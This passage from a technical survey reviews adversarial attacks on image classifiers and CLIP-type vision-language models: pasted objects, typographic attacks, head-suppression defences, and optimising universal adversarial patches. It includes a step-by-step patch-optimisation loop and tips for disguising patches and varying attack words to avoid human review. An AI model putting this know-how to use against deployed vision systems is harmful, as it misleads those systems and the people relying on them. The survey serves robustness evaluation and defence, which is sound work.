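"The Elephant in the Room" pasted an elephant into a photo of a room and tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and name it. A detector can report both an elephant and a chair, so the extra object does not create two competing right answers. Ideally, the detector adds one box for the elephant and leaves the others unchanged. Instead, the detectors sometimes missed the elephant or labelled it a chair, and they stopped detecting cups and books elsewhere in the room.

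Rosenfeld and colleagues moved new objects through 29 pictures in steps of 5 pixels. They scored each position by how well the boxes for the original objects matched the boxes from before the new object was added, with 1 as a perfect match. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions. The figure was 4.5% when they counted only positions where the new object covered none of the original ones, so covering explains much of the effect but not all of it.

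The sensitivity to position probably carries over to classifiers. Networks often shrink their internal maps by keeping one value per small neighbourhood, and a shift of a few pixels can change which values they keep. Hard edges around a pasted object and unlikely combinations of objects can also affect either kind of model. But unlikely combinations cannot fully explain the errors, because copying an object within the same photograph caused similar ones.

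Other parts of the explanation apply only to detectors. Most detectors delete boxes that overlap a more confident one. If the elephant hides a chair, a box that the chair's box had suppressed may reappear, and this can set off changes farther away. A classifier has no boxes, so this cannot happen. Effects at a distance are also less surprising in a classifier, since it combines evidence from the whole picture into one answer. To adapt the test to classifiers, one would paste the object only where it does not cover the labelled object, and record the top-1 answer at every position.

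### Finding natural objects that act like patches

Rosenfeld's team chose their objects at random, but Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used the model itself to find objects more likely to fool it. They optimised patches that made a ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies, using an image generator so that the patches would contain recognisable shapes. Many of the patches contained coloured circles, which gave the team the idea of trying a traffic light. When they pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee, the model went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

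The picture now contains two objects, so "bee" and "traffic light" would both be defensible labels, but "fly" is still an error. Another way to avoid the label problem is to count an error only when the classifier predicts a chosen wrong class that neither photograph contains.

The example shows that such combinations exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. For all but one of their attacks, the team tried up to ten natural objects, and they showed only the 6 of 50 pictures on which the object worked best. They call this evaluation a proof of concept.

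Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, used a search instead of a human guess to choose the images to paste. They ran ten optimised patches and 265,457 natural images through the model and compared the activity they produced in a late layer. They took 300 of the natural images most similar to the patches, leaving out any for which the target class was among the model's top ten predictions. They pasted each at random positions into 50 photographs and kept the ten that most raised the model's confidence in the target class.

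This search covered 5,000 pairs of classes that the model already tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural images kept, 6.9% made the model predict the target class at least half the time. In one recurring finding, a cat pasted onto an envelope made the model answer "carton". Selection and scoring apparently used the same 50 photographs of each class, so the rate on new photographs may be lower.

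For comparison, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the middle of photographs that belonged to the target class and screened them equally strictly. Of these, 10.4% succeeded at least half the time. The comparison patches did better than the misleading ones, but many of their successes may not be errors, because "carton" is a reasonable answer when a patch shows part of a carton. A tester who did not look at the patches' content would rate the comparison patches as the stronger attack.

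Adding a real photograph of another class to an image does not always make a classifier choose that class. In the 2021 experiments, which used shrunken photographs of randomly chosen target classes as patches, average confidence in the target class was only 0.24%. The later comparison used easily confused classes and kept only the best patches, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

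Similarity between the classes also affects how well the misleading images work. When the 2022 team tried to make the model classify clothing as traffic-related objects such as fire engines and street signs, only 1 of 1,000 natural images worked at least half the time, whereas the optimised patches for the same pairs usually did. Natural images that the model treats as similar to a patch therefore reproduce only part of its effect, at least when this search selects them.

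## Telling readable words from gibberish

Text in a picture can mislead a classifier in two ways. The letters hide pixels and add edges, as any overlay does, and the meaning of the words may also push the model towards a wrong class. Researchers call it a typographic attack when a model labels a beagle "toaster" because someone has written "toaster" in the picture. If the model gives some other wrong answer, the letters may simply have hidden too much of the dog.

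### Three strings in the same place

A tester can separate the two effects by rendering three strings on the same pictures: the name of a wrong class, a word unrelated to any class (such as "Tuesday"), and a nonsense string. All three use the same font, size, colour, opacity and position. Scrambling the letters of the class name is a convenient way to make the nonsense string, because "rtseaot" puts almost exactly as much ink on the picture as "toaster". A random string might be wider or narrower and cover a different part of the picture.

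The following accuracies are invented, for two imaginary models tested on the same 1,000 pictures.

| Text on the picture | Classifier trained on labels | Image-text model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Nonsense string | 64% | 68% |
| Unrelated word | 64% | 65% |
| Name of a wrong class | 63% | 41% |

The drop from no text to nonsense measures the effect of covering part of the image, including the false edges the letters add. It is 16 points for the label-trained classifier and 12 for the image-text model. The further drop from nonsense to the class name measures the effect of meaning, and it is 1 point for the label-trained classifier and 27 for the image-text model. A tester who used only class names would find total drops of 17 and 39 points and might conclude that the image-text model handles overlays badly, although covering affects it less than the other model. The image-text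 model loses 3 points more with the unrelated word than with nonsense, which would suggest that a real word does some harm even when it names no class.

A difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 pictures, replacing the nonsense with the class name changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong on 45 pictures and from wrong to right on 35. The net loss is 10 pictures, or 1 point, with a standard error of about √80 / 1,000, or 0.9 points.

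The model's wrong answers provide a second check, because many of them should be "toaster" if the model reads the word. Any overlay may make the model label some pictures "toaster", so the tester should measure how often this happens with the nonsense string and subtract that rate.

### Why some models read

CLIP learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them online. When a shop sign in a photograph and the photograph's caption both contain the word "bakery", reading the sign helps CLIP find the right caption. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) cites a finding that half the images in LAION-2B, a collection widely used to train open versions of CLIP, contain text. As a result of this training, the word "toaster" written in a picture can bring the numbers CLIP computes for the picture closer to those it computes for the class name "toaster".

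A classifier trained only on labels is never given the class names, so "toaster" is only a position in its list of classes. Training doesn't connect that position with the spelling of the word unless many of the toasters in the training pictures have the word printed on them. The classifier may still learn to treat any writing as evidence for ImageNet classes such as "menu" or "comic book", but then nonsense would do about as much harm as a real word. This argument is based on how the models are trained, and direct comparisons of the two kinds of model on matched words and nonsense appear to be scarce.

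Goh and colleagues first described typographic attacks on CLIP in 2021, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on such attacks against household robots, they attached handwritten labels to objects, and CLIP classified each object as whatever was written on its label. They suggested that the cause might be neurons that respond to a concept in any form, so that a picture of a thing and its written name activate the same neuron.

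If classifiers learn to read from text in their training pictures, removing that text should weaken their reading. *Less is More* (2023) reports that CLIP does become more robust when the text regions in its training data are removed. The test is demanding because it adds to every ImageNet picture the name of the class that an existing CLIP model most often confuses with the right one.

### Photographs with a blank note as control

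*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on it, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". Nine people took the pictures with nine phones, and the set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words.

Each photograph has two edited counterparts. For NoSCAM, the team painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. For SynthSCAM, they put the word back in a standard computer font, in the original ink colour. Comparing the blank note with the written one holds the object, the lighting and the note constant. Since the note is beside the object, the writing hides almost none of the object.

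The team gave each model only two possible answers, the object and the attack word. These are some of the accuracies they report:

| Model | Blank note | Handwriting | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a relative of CLIP | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
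| LLaVA 1.6 34B, which answers in words | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), which answers in words | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Across 99 image-text models of the CLIP type, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and the computer font by 36.

SCAM does not test nonsense text, so its comparison with a blank note cannot rule out that letter-like marks cause some of the errors. But the two-answer format gives indirect evidence that models read the word. A model that could make out nothing in the picture would be right about half the time, so visual disruption alone should not push accuracy far below 50%. OpenAI's models fall to 34% and 37% because the word leads them to choose the wrong answer it names. The format also hides errors that name neither the object nor the word, and choosing between "clock" and "taxi" is far easier than choosing among 1,000 classes.

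Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic text is just as effective as handwriting, though for the CLIP-type models it was more effective, by ten points on average. The two mostly misled the models on the same pictures. Among models that were over 90% accurate with the blank note, handwriting succeeded on an average of 359 pictures. Synthetic text succeeded on 341 of those, plus another 154 where handwriting failed. Synthetic text is therefore a good guide to which pictures are vulnerable, but it overstates how often handwriting would work.

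Model size made no clear difference among the CLIP-type models, but training data did. The same ViT-B/16 design scored 80.1% on the handwritten notes after training on the large version of the DataComp dataset and 68.4% after training on the extra-large version, perhaps because the extra data made it better at reading. Models with smaller tiles also tended to do worse, possibly because small tiles preserve the shapes of letters better. Accuracy fell as the notes took up more of the picture. Here a larger note mainly makes the word easier to read, whereas in an ordinary overlay test the drop might come from covering more of the picture.

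### Which word, and on which picture

Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of word matters, using a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. They kept the 30,940 ImageNet validation pictures that the model classified correctly and overlaid 579 one-word class names on all of them in opaque yellow letters at eight fixed positions. Some words made the model predict the class they named on more than 20% of pictures, others on less than 5%.

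The targeted success rate counts only answers that match the word, while the untargeted rate counts every wrong answer. Many errors counted only towards the untargeted rate because the text changed the label to something other than the word. The text may have caused some of these errors by covering part of the image. Others may come from the word's meaning, if it shifts the classifier's answer towards a related class.

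Attacks succeeded more often when the word was more similar to the picture, whether the word was strong or weak. Wang and colleagues measured this similarity by comparing the numbers CLIP produced for the clean picture with those it produced for the word. They then gave every picture a different word, because a person or program checking a batch of uploads might notice a repeated one. Choosing the words by similarity raised the success rate by 21% over random assignment, and it also helped against InstructBLIP, a model that answers in words.

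They explain that a similar word has to move the picture only a short distance to reach a neighbouring class. But the similarity also makes it harder to tell whether the answer changed because of what the word means or because the letters covered part of the picture. If "basset" is written on a beagle and the answer changes to "basset", the letters may simply have hidden the few details that distinguish the two breeds. Writing a scrambled "basset" on the same beagle would help to tell these explanations apart. Without that test, part of the rise with similarity could come from pictures that any overlay would have moved into the neighbouring class.

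The earlier *Language-biased image classification* (2022) seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result. It adapts a psychological test in which people name a picture with a word written over it, and finds that words disturb CLIP regardless of how their meaning relates to the picture. But the two papers use different measures. Wang and colleagues point out that two classes may be close inside CLIP only because training failed to separate them, not because they are similar in meaning. Perhaps closeness within the model affects the success rate but closeness in meaning does not.

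### Border, many small texts or one large text

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used another CLIP ViT-B/32 to compare three placements of the same words on ImageNet pictures. They wrote the word along the border, scattered many small copies across the picture, or printed one large copy that did not fully cover the object.

Averaged over the 29 listed words, the model answered with the written word on 39% of pictures with border text, 36% with many small texts and 22% with one large text. This suggests that covering the picture is not the main cause, since border text had the largest effect even though it mostly leaves the middle free. Repetition may explain why border text and many small texts had more effect than one large text, but the experiment does not vary it separately.

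The choice of word mattered even more than placement. "Orange" succeeded on 57% to 84% of pictures, depending on placement, while "projectile" succeeded on almost none, wherever it was placed.

The ranking of placements is tentative because the paper's figures disagree. In its later defence experiments, attacks on the undefended model succeed about 39% of the time for all three placements. "Cloak", for instance, succeeds on 36% of pictures in each placement, whereas the list of words gives 78% for the border, 42% for small copies and 36% for one large copy. The later figures for individual words all resemble the list's figures for one large copy, so the team may have used the same baseline for all three placements.

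### The few experiments with nonsense

Published tests of text in pictures rarely include a nonsense string. The closest match to the control described above is in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the Stroop test from psychology. In the Stroop test, people see a printed colour word and have to name the colour of the ink. They tend to be slower and make more mistakes when the word doesn't match the ink, such as "RED" printed in blue.

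The team wrote ten colour words in ten colours of ink. On the 90 pictures where the word and ink conflicted, CLIP picked the right ink colour only about 20% of the time. When they scrambled the letters but kept the font, size, position and ink the same, it picked the right colour about 78% of the time. The ink was just as visible in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the readable word. But the pictures contained only text, so the experiment cannot measure how much of an object the letters would hide.

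Nonsense words can also influence a model that reads text. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found that CLIP is good at matching nonsense words too, which suggests that it processes spelling separately from meaning. A scrambled class name might therefore still resemble the original, so "toastre" would be a poor control for "toaster". A tester can reduce this risk by using several scrambled versions and discarding any that the text network places close to a class name.

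Stimberg and colleagues don't include a matched gibberish version of TextOverlay, so the effect of its 13 strings is hard to interpret. The wording probably has little effect on a label-trained classifier, but a CLIP model's score could reflect the pixels the text covers, the misleading words, or both.

A word that names something outside the 16 scored groups could still shift the model's confidence among them. Comparing the 13 strings would show whether some do more harm than others, but they may also differ in length and in how much of the image they cover. Isolating the effect of meaning would require redrawing the overlay with scrambled strings and testing the same models again.

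### Finding and suppressing the parts that read

*Dyslexify* (2025) describes small classifiers, called probes, that predict either the object or the written word in an image from CLIP's internal activations. At the last layer, the probes correctly predicted the written word more than 99% of the time in every model tested. That layer therefore contains information about the word, but the probes cannot show which parts of the model put it there or whether those parts cause classification errors.

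The search concentrates on attention heads. Each attention layer of a vision transformer contains several heads, which work in parallel and control how much information passes from one tile to another. CLIP's transformers also have a class token, an extra entry that gathers information from the tiles and supplies the numbers that represent the whole picture. A head that passes mainly information about lettering to the class token is a likely route for a typographic attack.

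Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, find such heads without training anything. They add text to the margins of 1,280 unlabelled ImageNet pictures, so they know which tiles contain letters. For each head, they draw many random directions in the space of its outputs. Let A_j be the share of attention that goes to tile j, and V_j the strength of that tile's contribution in one such direction. The head's total output in that direction, F, and its sensitivity to the tile's raw attention score s_j are

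$$F = \sum_k A_k V_k, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

The sensitivity is positive if the tile contributes more than the weighted average. Liu and colleagues set negative values to zero and average the rest separately over the text tiles (T) and the other tiles (O). The text score is T / (T + O). If T were 0.06 and O were 0.02, the score would be 0.75. They average each head's scores over directions and pictures, and by default select the heads whose average is at least one standard deviation above the mean for their layer. In these heads, they make the class token attend only to itself, so no information from the tiles reaches it through those heads.

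The IN-100-Text dataset tests the method on text that looks like part of the scene. It was made from 5,000 validation pictures in 100 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model added the name of a random wrong class to each picture in one of seven forms, such as a neon sign, a billboard or a speech balloon. The edits changed 16% of the pixels on average, with a median of 11.5%. Unlike SCAM, IN-100-Text has no version with blank signs, so its scores combine the effects of the word, the new object and whatever that object covers.

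Liu and colleagues compared their method with two others. Defense-Prefix learns an extra piece of text to put before the class names, which requires labelled pictures. Dyslexify also redirects the attention of selected heads but finds them through a step-by-step search. These are average accuracies over five CLIP models:

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | IN-100-Text | Clean ImageNet-100 |
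|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

On IN-100-Text, the share of answers that matched the written word fell from 34% to 10% on average. PAINT has only 110 pictures and Disentangling 171, so small differences on these two sets mean little. RTA-100 has 1,000, but its makeup is less clear. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) introduced it as a real-world dataset, whereas Liu and colleagues describe it as a mixture of real and synthetic attacks. When they applied a version of their method to models that give written answers to questions about pictures, average accuracy under attack rose by less than 2 points.

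Suppressing the same heads on every picture lowers accuracy somewhat on pictures without text. In the team's follow-up, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how strongly each selected head contributes to the class token on text-free pictures, then suppress it only when its contribution is unusually large. They report that this keeps the protection with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

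Żukowska and colleagues look for connections between components instead of whole heads. They run the model on a picture with and without the text, replace the signal along one connection at a time, and select the connections that matter for the wrong answer. They then average the difference the text makes to the signals and subtract from each new signal the part that points in that direction. With one large text, the share of answers matching the word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen connections did not have this effect, which is good evidence that the selected ones carry information about the text. But the team reported results for 13 words selected because they worked well as attacks, so the defence may be less effective on other words.

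Such interventions can also roughly substitute for the gibberish control. In the same experiment, the large text lowered the undefended model's accuracy from 57.0% to 34.7%, a loss of 22.3 points. With the defence on, the text lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 50.0%, a loss of 5.8 points. If the defence affected only the model's ability to read, about three quarters of the original loss came from the word's meaning. The rest came from the text covering part of the picture, the false edges it added and any reading that remained. Putting a scrambled word in the same place would test that estimate directly.

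## Optimising an adversarial patch

A program computes the pixels of an adversarial patch, whereas people choose the words, icons and photographs for an overlay or a distractor image. The program usually starts from random noise and uses the model's weights to improve the patch.

### One patch for every picture

Brown and colleagues wanted a single patch that would make a classifier answer "toaster" on any picture, wherever in the picture the patch lay. In symbols, this aim is

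$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

Here p is the patch, x is a training picture, t is a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size, and l is a location in the picture. A applies t to the patch and pastes the result onto x at l. The target class is ŷ, and E is the average over random choices of x, t and l. The best patch gives the highest average log-confidence in the target class.

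Because of the logarithm, pictures on which the patch does not yet work influence it more than those on which it already does. The slope of the log-confidence with respect to the target's score is 1 − p, where p is now the model's confidence in the target. The slope with respect to any other class's score is minus the model's confidence in that class. In the earlier three-class example, the scores for the beagle picture were 6 for "beagle", 4 for "basset" and 1 for "toaster". The slopes are then −0.88, −0.12 and +0.99, so raising the toaster score and lowering the beagle score both help a great deal. Once the toaster score has reached 8, the slope with respect to it is only 0.13, so the picture contributes little to further changes in the patch.

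A patch can score better on this objective and still have a lower success rate. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" 99% confidence on one picture and 0.1% on another, while a second patch gives it 40% on both. The average log-confidence is −3.5 for the first patch and −0.9 for the second, so the second scores better. But the first patch changes the label of one picture, while the second changes neither if some other class has more than 40% confidence on each.

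### The training loop

Nobody can compute the average over all pictures, positions and angles, so the program estimates it from random samples. It repeats the following steps, usually thousands of times:

1. Take a picture from the training set, leaving out pictures of the target class.
2. Draw a random transformation: a position, an angle and perhaps a size.
3. Transform the patch and paste it onto the picture.
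4. Run the result through the model and compute the loss, which is minus the log-confidence in the target class.
5. Calculate how the loss depends on each number in the patch, and change each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Clip the patch to valid colours by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the patch changes. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 numbers to adjust. Programs usually average the result of step 5 over many pictures before each change to the patch, which makes the estimate less erratic.

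Pasting the patch is alpha blending with an opacity of 1, where the patch is the overlay and its outline is the mask. Every value in the result is a weighted sum of picture and patch values, so the program can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch. If the program has rotated the patch, each pasted pixel mixes several neighbouring patch pixels, and each of those gets a share of the gradient.

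Without the clipping in step 6, the program could push a red value to 1.7, which image files can't store and printers can't print. Measuring the success rate with such values would overstate what the patch can do. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023) list their version of the loop line by line in *ImageNet-Patch* without a clipping step, and Brown and colleagues do not mention one either. Anyone who reimplements the method from these descriptions should add it.

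### Why the patch works anywhere, and on paper

Researchers call averaging over random transformations during optimisation "expectation over transformation". Brown and colleagues adapted it from Athalye and colleagues, who had used it to make 3D-printed objects that networks misclassified at various angles and sizes. Athalye's team altered the surface of a particular object, such as a turtle that networks classified as a rifle. Brown's team also averaged over pictures, so their patch does not depend on what else is in the scene.

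A patch optimised for one spot in one photograph could depend on details that help only there. Suppose brightening one patch pixel raises the log-confidence by 3 units when the patch lies on the lawn but lowers it by 2.9 when the patch lies on the dog's back. The average gain is only 0.05, so the loop barely changes that pixel. If brightening another pixel raises the log-confidence by 1 unit in both places, the loop changes it twenty times as much. Over thousands of draws, the patch accumulates changes that help nearly everywhere, while those that help in only a few places mostly cancel out.

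Random sizes have a similar effect on fine detail. When the program shrinks the patch to half its height and width, each pasted pixel is roughly the average of four patch pixels, so a checkerboard of single black and white pixels becomes flat grey. Such a pattern does nothing in the draws where the patch is small, so the optimised patch consists mainly of larger shapes and areas of colour.

The loop's averaging over position, angle and size also helps a printed patch, because a sticker in a photograph may appear anywhere, somewhat tilted and at an unknown size. The printer and lens blur the patch's finest details, though large shapes survive. But Brown and colleagues did not optimise the patch for printing, and the transformations they describe do not include changes of colour or lighting. A tester who wants a sticker to work under different lamps can add random shifts of brightness and colour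 to step 2.

In the banana demonstration, Brown's team used VGG16, a convolutional network and one of the five models on which they had optimised the patch. The demonstration therefore shows that the patch can still work after being printed, but only on a model its makers already had. The team also tried the printed patch on Demitasse, another developer's image-recognition app, where it had some effect, but only when it took up a significant part of the picture. They suggest this may be because the patch was not optimised for printing.

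### A patch against a photograph of a toaster

To measure how much the patch depends on access to the model, Brown and colleagues compared four versions:

| Version | Models used to make it | Models used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model patch | One | The same one |
| Ensemble patch | Five together | The same five, averaged |
| Patch for an unseen model | Four together | The fifth |
| Photograph of a toaster | None | The control for the patches |

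The five models were Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19, all convolutional networks trained on the ImageNet classes. For each version and size of the patch, the team pasted it at random locations on 400 random test pictures. With 400 pictures, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between the versions could be due to chance. The team published the success rates only as curves against patch size.

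The toaster photograph, a distractor image, did much worse than the patches, even though "toaster" is a defensible answer when the picture contains a toaster. The patches therefore probably do more than show the model a toaster.

However, the comparison uses only one photograph, and a different one might fool the classifier more often. The search by Casper and colleagues found natural images that changed the label on at least half the test pictures for certain pairs of similar classes. The four versions also lack a square of random noise, which would show how many correct answers are lost merely because a patch hides part of the picture. With both a well-chosen photograph and a noise square as controls, a tester could separate the effects of covering the picture, adding a real object and optimising the pixels.

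The unseen-model version is the fairest comparison with the photograph, since neither is made using the model under test. But the four models used to optimise the patch learned the same classes from the same kind of data as the fifth, and two of the five, VGG16 and VGG19, have similar designs. A patch that transfers well among these five may not transfer as well to a model with a very different design.

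An optimised patch can look like ordinary decoration. Brown and colleagues also made patches that resemble a tie-dyed peace sign, using the peace sign as the mask and adding a penalty for the patch's L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern. The disguised patches kept much of their effect. Someone reviewing or sorting test pictures by eye could easily mistake one for an ordinary sticker.

### LaVAN and other early patches

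Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg published LaVAN ("localized and visible adversarial noise") in 2018, soon after Brown's paper. Pintor and colleagues describe it as an attempt to get the same result with a smaller patch, placed where the picture contains no other object. Any error it causes is therefore not due to the object being covered. According to their comparison, LaVAN optimises the noise on one model at a time and varies only its location, and its paper does not show that the noise transfers to other models.

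The same comparison covers 12 earlier attacks. The oldest, by Sharif and colleagues, uses printed spectacle frames to evade face recognition. Only Brown's attack and a later one on traffic-sign recognition optimise one patch on several models together. Pintor and colleagues chose Brown's method because they needed patches that would work on models they had not used in the optimisation.

### ImageNet-Patch, ten patches for every model

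Making a new patch for every model takes time, and a badly tuned optimisation loop can produce a weak patch that makes the model look robust. ImageNet-Patch avoids this by reusing ten finished patches as a static test. Each patch targets a different class: soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock or cellular phone.

Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches on three convolutional networks together: AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. They simply added up the losses:

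$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J} L(x_j \oplus A\delta,\; y_t;\; \theta_m)\right]$$

Here δ is the patch, A is a random transformation, and ⊕ pastes the patch onto picture x_j. The target class is y_t, the weights of model m are θ_m, and L is the loss from step 4. The team used 20 pictures per patch, each from a different class and none from the target class. In each of the 5,000 rounds, they ran all 20 pictures through all three models before updating the patch once, for a total of 300,000 loss calculations per patch. This amount of computation is the main reason for reusing patches.

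The patches are 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 picture. The program rotated them by up to 22.5 degrees either way and moved them by up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis. Unlike Brown's team, Pintor's team did not vary their size. They then pasted each patch, again with random rotations and shifts, onto the same 5,000 validation pictures, which produced 50,000 test pictures.

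The team tested 127 models and reported detailed results for 15, including the three they had used to make the patches. (Their introduction wrongly describes all 15 as new to the patches.) The table shows a selection. The arrows lead from accuracy without the patch to accuracy with it, and "target" is the share of all pictures, including those the model got wrong without a patch, on which the model gave the patch's target class.

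| Model | Digital accuracy | Digital target | Printed accuracy | Printed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used to make the patches) | 56.2% → 11.3% | 25.6% | 32.2% → 11.1% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% → 28.9% | 43.1% | 57.8% → 28.9% | 23.3% |
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% → 9.4% | 61.0% | 45.6% → 22.2% | 34.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% → 46.9% | 9.0% | 42.2% → 31.1% | 6.7% |
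| MobileNet | 73.7% → 54.1% | 1.7% | 78.9% → 34.4% | 2.2% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% → 41.2% | 10.6% | 72.2% → 13.3% | 15.6% |
| A ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 64.1% → 48.6% | 0.3% | 43.3% → 21.1% | 2.2% |
| A model with much more training data | 83.8% → 77.4% | 0.8% | 100% → 100% | 0% |

The patches transferred poorly as targeted attacks. On average, the three models used to optimise the patches predicted the target class for 43% of pictures, and the 12 new models for only 4%. But the new models lost an average of 18.5 points of accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 15.5 points even though it almost never predicted the target class, so a tester who recorded only the targeted rate would conclude that the patches hardly affect it.

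Counting only top predictions also understates how well the patch transfers. GoogLeNet ranked the target class first on 9% of pictures but in its top five on 33%, so the patch had raised the target's score on many pictures where another class still ranked first.

It is less clear how much of the 18.5-point loss comes from merely covering 5% of the picture. Pintor and colleagues also tested all 127 models with random patches, and accuracy with these rose almost in a straight line with clean accuracy. Clean accuracy was a less accurate predictor of performance with the optimised patches, so their effect differs between models in a way that clean accuracy alone does not explain. A tester can measure this effect for a given model by running random patches in the same positions and subtracting the loss they cause from the loss with the optimised patches.

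The scores also overestimate how well a model would do against a determined attacker. An attacker with GoogLeNet's weights would optimise a patch on GoogLeNet itself, and the results on the first three models suggest how much stronger such a patch could be. Pintor and colleagues call their test approximate for this reason, and recommend it as a first check. A poor score is good evidence that a model is vulnerable, but a good score may only mean that the model differs from three fairly old and small networks.

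The three ready-made patches in the obfuscation benchmark of Stimberg and colleagues come from this set. If they are placed in the corners of the image at their original size, their centres are 87 pixels from the image's centre along each axis, which is outside the range of positions that Pintor's team used in the optimisation.

The scoring in that benchmark can also miss a targeted effect, because it leaves out the confidence in "cellular telephone", the target of one of the ten patches. If a patch raises only that class's score, softmax lowers the confidence in all other classes by the same factor, and the group with the highest average stays the same. The patch can cause an error in this benchmark only if it also changes the scores of classes within the 16 groups.

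### Printed patches in photographs

Pintor and colleagues also printed the ten patches, applied them to a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, and photographed each combination in three arrangements, which gave 90 pictures. They conclude that printed patches are less effective than digital ones, perhaps because of the print quality or the light.

For the three models used to make the patches, the average targeted rate fell from 43% in the digital test to 23% in the photographs. For the 12 new models, however, it rose from 4% to 6%, and the average loss of accuracy rose from 18.5 points to 28. One model, trained on altered pictures, lost 14 points in the digital test and 51 in the photographs.

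These averages cover only three objects and could easily differ for another set. The photographs also lack a control with a blank sheet or a printed square of random colours the same size as the patch. If the printed patches hid more of the lemon than the digital patches hid of a typical ImageNet object, the larger loss could come from hiding the object rather than from the patch's pattern. The SCAM photographs use blank notes as this kind of control for handwriting.

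*IAP* (2025) presents patches that are meant to be hard to notice and reports an average success rate of 70% when they are printed, across five kinds of object. This is higher than Pintor's targeted rates but not comparable with them, because it is an untargeted rate, which counts any wrong answer. The trial was also small, with five pictures per object.

### Adding noise to the patches

For *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal tested ten models on 5,000 pictures, using the same ten patches and three kinds of noise. Gaussian noise shifts every value by a small random amount. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Each kind of noise had one fixed strength.

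| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, patch and Gaussian noise | Target, patch | Target, patch and Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 46.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 19.7% | 7.0% | 27.7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.1% | 51.6% | 6.9% | 4.5% | 30.7% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 85.1% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Swin-Tiny, another transformer | 85.7% | 83.7% | 67.0% | 0.7% | 8.9% |

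Impulse noise usually lowered accuracy the most, to 12.5% for ResNet-50 and 1.6% for ResNet-18. Kumar and Agarwal conclude that testing patches alone understates their practical effect.

The accuracies alone cannot establish this, because they don't include a result for noise without a patch. If noise and patch acted independently, each would remove the same fraction of correct answers with or without the other. The patch leaves ViT-B/16 with 97% of its correct answers, so noise that lowered its accuracy to 70% would explain the combined result without any interaction. For ResNet-50, noise alone would have to lower accuracy to 27%. One extra run per model, with noise but no patch, would show whether the two interact.

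The targeted rates are better evidence, because there is no obvious reason why noise alone would make a model predict "soap dispenser" or "electric guitar" on exactly the pictures with the corresponding patch. With noise, the share of such predictions roughly quadrupled for ResNet-50 and rose nearly sevenfold for MobileNet-V2. This is probably because noise blurs the fine details that identify the real object, while the large, strongly coloured shapes of the patch remain, but Kumar and Agarwal did not test this explanation. The transformers also predicted the target class more often, but on no more than 11% of pictures, whatever the kind of noise.

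All ten patches were optimised on convolutional networks, so these figures do not show that transformers resist patches in general. A patch optimised on ViT-B/16 itself might do far more harm than one optimised on AlexNet and the other convolutional networks.

### Patches that help recognition

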